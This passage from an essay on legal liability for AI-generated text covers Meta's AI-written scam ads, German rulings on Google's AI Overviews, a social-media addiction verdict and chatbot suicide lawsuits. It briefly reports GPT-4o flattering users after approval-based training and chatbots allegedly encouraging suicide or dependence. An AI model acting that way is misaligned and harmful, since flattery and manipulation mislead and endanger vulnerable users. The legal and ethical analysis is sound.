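| Flexible Format | Chooses the images, the layout and where the ad appears |
| Dynamic Creative | Combines the advertiser's pictures, text and audio in new ways for each viewer |
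| Advantage+ Creative | Uses generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text |

This time Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of his opinion, which describes how a Reuters journalist tested Advantage+ Creative by requesting an ad about making 10 percent a week. The tool produced several, including one that promised readers tired of living paycheck to paycheck a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed a prompt from the scammers, but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta".

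Meta had argued that its tools were neutral. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) reports that Seeborg replied that a service may structure the information its users provide but loses protection if it creates the information itself. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, suggests a broad reading of the ruling, in which Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes but may still cover text that the model copies word for word.

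The two rulings fit the accountability claim well. On the same day, the same judge protected Meta from liability for spreading a scam but declined to protect it from liability for allegedly helping to write one. If other courts follow *Bouck*, Meta could be partly responsible for text from the click-trained model described earlier, even though an advertiser approves each version.

However, the distinction between the rulings is less clear than it looks, because neither established what Meta's software had done. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. The scammers in *Suddeth* bought their ads through Meta's Ads Manager, which also offers the AI tools. They might have used those tools, but the plaintiffs did not allege it. Seeborg gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file a new version of their complaint. In the original, they said that the full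 extent of Meta's conduct was concealed in the company's own records. A victim may therefore be unable to tell whether Meta selected an ad or helped write it, even though the difference could decide the case.

Seeborg also noted that a colleague had gone further in 2024, in *Forrest v. Meta*, a case about fake endorsements of cryptocurrency. As Seeborg read the ruling, optimizing an ad's appearance to drive engagement was enough to remove Section 230 protection. A company might then lose that protection by rearranging an advertiser's own pictures, even if it generated no text.

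### How Meta still won

After the plaintiffs in *Bouck* argued that Meta was an author of the ads, Meta used the argument against them. A 1998 federal law, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, bars many group lawsuits that use state law to seek damages for false statements about securities. Meta said that if it had helped write the ads, the case was about its own false statements to people buying shares, and the Act barred it.

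Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on June 11. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta's statements drew them into the scam but did not matter to their decision to buy. Seeborg replied that the 1998 law applied if the statements mattered, and that the claims failed anyway if they didn't. On July 17 another judge in the same district ruled that the law barred two similar lawsuits.

The investors could in theory sue under federal securities law instead, but according to the post on Goldman's blog, they probably won't, because such claims are hard to plead. This trap is specific to securities, so someone who bought a useless diet pill because of an AI-written ad would not be caught by it. Even so, *Bouck* shows that a plaintiff can get past the question of authorship and still recover nothing.

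### Google's AI Overviews in Munich and Berlin

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, draw on other people's pages but are written in a model's words. In 2026 two German courts disagreed about whether these summaries count as Google's own content.

The Munich case began in January, when someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam". The overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed warning signs such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and included advice not to pay unjustified demands. The model had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. A law firm's article cited in the overview did not mention the publisher.

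On May 28, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a related company. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, partly because the model had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and order, beginning with the word "yes". More importantly, the overview contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for them because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

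German courts normally treat search engines more leniently. The country's highest civil court had ruled that a search engine only has to act after someone points out an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web and people need search engines to use it. The Munich court declined to extend this rule to AI Overviews, because people can search without them and Google can check a summary against the pages it came from.

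Google also argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can defame someone even if the article inside corrects it. The court's strongest argument was that if Google was not responsible, nobody was. The publishers could not sue the websites behind the overview, because those websites had never accused them of anything.

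Four days later, the Berlin regional court LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's request for an order against the same feature. Users had asked for cheap imitations of famous perfumes, and the overviews named the originals alongside the imitations and linked to their sellers. The company said this infringed its trademarks.

Under European law, a company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The Berlin court found that Google met neither condition. It held that a reasonably attentive user would see the overview as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to be creating its own content. It also held that Google had no decisive influence on the overview's content, because that content depended on what other people had published. Ads for imitations above some overviews made no difference,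 because the European Union's top court had already ruled that selling ads linked to a trademark is not the same as using the trademark.

The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out that the Munich court ruled on false statements of fact, while the Berlin court ruled on trademarks and unfair competition. The overviews in the Berlin case also seem to have summarized their sources fairly accurately. A court could accept both rulings by treating an accurate summary as the sources' content and an invented accusation as Google's.

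The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because they meant different things by control. The Munich court looked at who controls the system, and the Berlin court looked at who determines a particular answer. The Decoder's article argues that the Berlin view is weak, since Google chooses the model, its settings and the way answers appear. That criticism seems right, because Google could not improve its overviews if it had no influence over what they said.

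The Berlin court's view of the user also has a weakness, because a reader who assumes that an AI Overview just summarizes its linked pages will often be mistaken. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the startup Oumi found that AI Overviews were right 91 percent of the time, but that the linked pages did not support 56 percent of the correct answers.

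Both rulings came in proceedings for temporary orders, so higher courts may still change the outcome. In June, Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the Munich decision, which was "not yet final". Xpert.Digital quotes a statement, apparently from Google, that the company disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal.

### Liability for design

Plaintiffs can avoid the question of authorship by suing over how a company built its product. A jury in Los Angeles accepted this argument against Meta and YouTube on March 25, 2026, the day after Seeborg's two rulings.

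The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she had run to the school bathroom to check her likes and had developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. They did not ask the jury to blame any particular post.

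The companies replied that her medical records described abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. But the jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and it did not have to find that the apps were the only cause. It awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment. Meta's share was 70 percent, or $4.2 million.

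Meta and YouTube asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in June, writing that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform" (quoted by Mondaq). She had repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on anything that Section 230 protects. ABC News reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026) and that YouTube followed less than a week later (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

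The appeals will likely depend on whether design can be separated from content. A notification at 3 a.m. can wake a child whatever its content, which supports the verdict. Autoplay is harder to separate from content, because a feed that automatically played videos nobody liked would not keep anyone watching. Meta can argue that the harm came from the videos and that the feature only delivered them, which would make the case similar to *Suddeth*.

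The jury held two recommender companies responsible without identifying any creator, so the verdict will weaken the comparison in the accountability claim if it stands. Features that keep people scrolling are also a direct result of pursuing engagement, so a lawsuit over those features addresses the engagement metric more closely than an argument about who wrote a post.

Plaintiffs still have to prove that the design contributed to the harm. This is difficult with the evidence available to outside auditors, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over more. KGM's lawyers showed the jury a Meta memo reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13.

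### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have brought similar lawsuits against companies whose chatbots generate their own replies. In the best known, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024.

Character.AI did not use Section 230 as a defense and relied instead on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Pete Furlong, a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology who worked on the case, said this amounted to recognizing that the Section 230 defense was probably not valid for chatbots. The omission is some evidence of that, but a company can also leave out an argument for tactical reasons. In May 2025 a federal judge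 in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

Other plaintiffs have since sued OpenAI, including families who say ChatGPT encouraged children to take their own lives, which the company denies. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mondaq expects cases like Florida's to rely on claims of defective design and failure to warn users of known dangers, such as emotional dependence or reinforced delusions.

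A company could still invoke Section 230 by arguing that a model only processes other people's text, or that it handles every prompt in the same neutral way. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that the protection often still applies when AI pulls out quotations or snippets, as a search engine does, but that a chatbot's personalized replies look more like authored speech. Her distinction would put a chatbot in the same category as the Munich overview. In August 2026, Crowell said courts had still not settled whether Section 230 protects products that summarize or transform content.

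Design claims are harder to separate from content when the product is a chatbot. In Los Angeles, the lawyers could object to autoplay without relying on what the videos contained. An assistant's main feature is the text it writes, so a claim that its design is dangerous will usually be a claim about its words. This matters little under Section 230 if the words are the company's own, but it matters a great deal under the First Amendment, because a company that admits authorship can argue that the state is punishing its speech.

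American courts have not settled how much protection a model's output deserves. The Munich court gave such output little weight. According to The Decoder, the court reasoned that an AI's opinion results from an algorithm and does not express anyone's conviction.

### Online-safety laws and private replies

Legislators wrote most online-safety laws with user posts in mind, so they may not cover text that a company's own model writes for one person.

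Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search services and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained in a November 2024 open letter that it covers some chatbots, such as those that search several websites or let users share chatbot-generated content with each other. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over the images that Grok posted there. But a chatbot that answers one person in private, without searching the web, could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the British government said it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

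The European Union's Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that host information provided by users, and it also imposes duties on online services. In the Munich case, Google could not use this protection because the court had found that the overview was Google's own content. The strictest duties are for very large services, and they apply to ChatGPT only through its search function. A smaller companion app might have neither the protection nor those duties, and people harmed by it would have to rely on ordinary national law.

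US Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it.

### Many hands

Courts have to decide whether a specific defendant broke a specific rule, while philosophers have considered why it is so hard to hold anyone responsible for what computers do.

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes four barriers to holding people accountable for harm caused by computer systems. The first, "many hands", is that so many people build a system that no one person seems to have caused the harm. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

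All four appear in the 2026 cases. Google said its overviews can occasionally miss context, treating errors as a normal part of the product. Meta's terms of service prohibited advertisers from running scams, but Seeborg read them as containing no promise that Meta would do anything specific to stop scams, so the contract claim in *Suddeth* failed.

Meta also came close to blaming its software in *Bouck*, where the plaintiffs had to show that Meta knew about the fraud. One ad showed a well-known Wall Street analyst apparently offering free stock tips, with a daily return several times what American shares usually earn in a year. Meta said it relied heavily on automated review, which might miss violations. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance just because it had given "some software program" the first look.

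Most people would probably agree with him about that ad. But the post on Goldman's blog objects that he passed too quickly over the question of when a company knows something that only its software has processed. If processing always counted as knowledge, a company that scanned every message for fraud would count as knowing about all the fraud it failed to recognize, and might be safer scanning nothing.

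Generating content directly removes creators from the group that shares responsibility for it, but adds other people. One company may train a model, a second adapt it, and a third build a companion app on it and write the system prompt. Raters, users and outside writers also influence the replies. Responsibility is fairly easy to trace for ChatGPT, because OpenAI does most of this work itself, but much harder when a small firm builds an app on an open model that someone else has retrained.

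### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for what a machine does, he wrote, only if they understand it well enough to predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. In that case, he argued, neither of them is responsible for the harm, and we can't sensibly blame the machine either.

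The Berlin court's reasoning was somewhat similar. It relieved Google of responsibility partly because it found that Google did not determine what the overviews said.

The best reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance of it. A brewer doesn't know which customer will drive home drunk. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted each of GPT-4o's flattering replies, but the company chose the reward and released the model despite some testers' doubts. Since then, any developer that trains on approval has had a public warning that doing so may produce flattery.

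Accepting unpredictability as an excuse would also create a bad incentive. Köbis and colleagues found that people are more willing to set a machine a profit goal than to tell it to lie. If setting the goal carried no responsibility, a company would do best to choose a metric and avoid looking closely at how its model raised it.

Matthias's argument is more convincing when a failure is new and careful testing would have missed it. Blaming the developer would then be unfair, but making it pay may still be reasonable. The law can do this with strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness and which Nissenbaum recommended for faulty consumer software. The Munich court ordered Google to stop, and that type of order also requires no finding of fault.

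### Developer, deployer and user

Generated text usually involves three parties: the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built the product around it, and the user who wrote the prompt. They may control different things.

| Party | What it controls | What it can usually foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, rewards, refusals, and when to release a model | Failures that testing or earlier incidents have revealed |
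| Deployer | The system prompt, connected tools, age limits, and who the product is for | The kinds of people who will use it, and what they will use it for |
| Prompting user | The request, and what happens to the reply | The likely effects of a deliberately harmful request |

The user's share of responsibility depends heavily on who is harmed. A scammer who asks for a fraudulent ad intends the harm and is the main wrongdoer. A lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot also writes the prompts, but he is the victim, and the developer and deployer know far more than he does about how the product might affect him.

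A deployer bears more of the responsibility when it aims its product at people who are easily harmed. A general model that flatters 10 percent of its users may be a nuisance in a coding tool but dangerous in an app for people in crisis. The developer may not know that the app exists, particularly if it gave the model away. A developer that sells access to the model and receives complaints about the app has less of an excuse.

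These shares of moral blame don't have to add up to 100 percent. If two people push a car off a cliff and either could have stopped it, each is fully to blame. Shares of damages do have to add up, because someone has to divide the payment, as the Los Angeles jury did when it assigned 70 percent to Meta. So a company can be right that others were also at fault and still be just as blameworthy.

The same reasoning applies to a recommender, with the creator in place of the prompting user. The creator of a dangerous video is responsible for making it, and the platform is responsible for showing it to children who had not asked for it. Section 230 often stops American courts from considering the platform's share of the responsibility, but it governs who can be sued, and Congress could change it without changing anyone's moral responsibility.

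### Making a company pay or change

Damages matter most when the person mainly at fault is out of reach. In the two July cases, the plaintiffs said that criminal networks in China had run the scams, so Meta was the only defendant they had much hope of collecting from, even if they could identify the scammers.

Damages also have to be large enough to matter to the companies. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a jar of M&Ms, each standing for a billion dollars of the companies' worth. The $6 million award was less than 1 percent of the amount one M&M represented. But the trial was a test case for about 2,000 others. If each ended in the same award, the total would be about $12 billion, though many would probably settle for less or fail.

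A court order can change a product more directly than damages, but it may be very narrow. The Munich court threatened Google with a fine of up to €250,000 for each time it repeats the banned claims about the two publishers. By then the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse one of the publishers with a dubious company. The court still thought an order was necessary, because the model could generate the same accusations again. The order doesn't protect the next company that an overview confuses with a fraudster. That company would have to notice the error, complain, and perhaps sue.

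A public authority can also ask a court to order changes to a product. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, and Meta said it would appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, planned to ask a judge in the next phase of the case to make Meta change its apps. Such an order could protect every young user in the state, including those who never sue. It would also apply to a recommender, even though other people made the content it selects.
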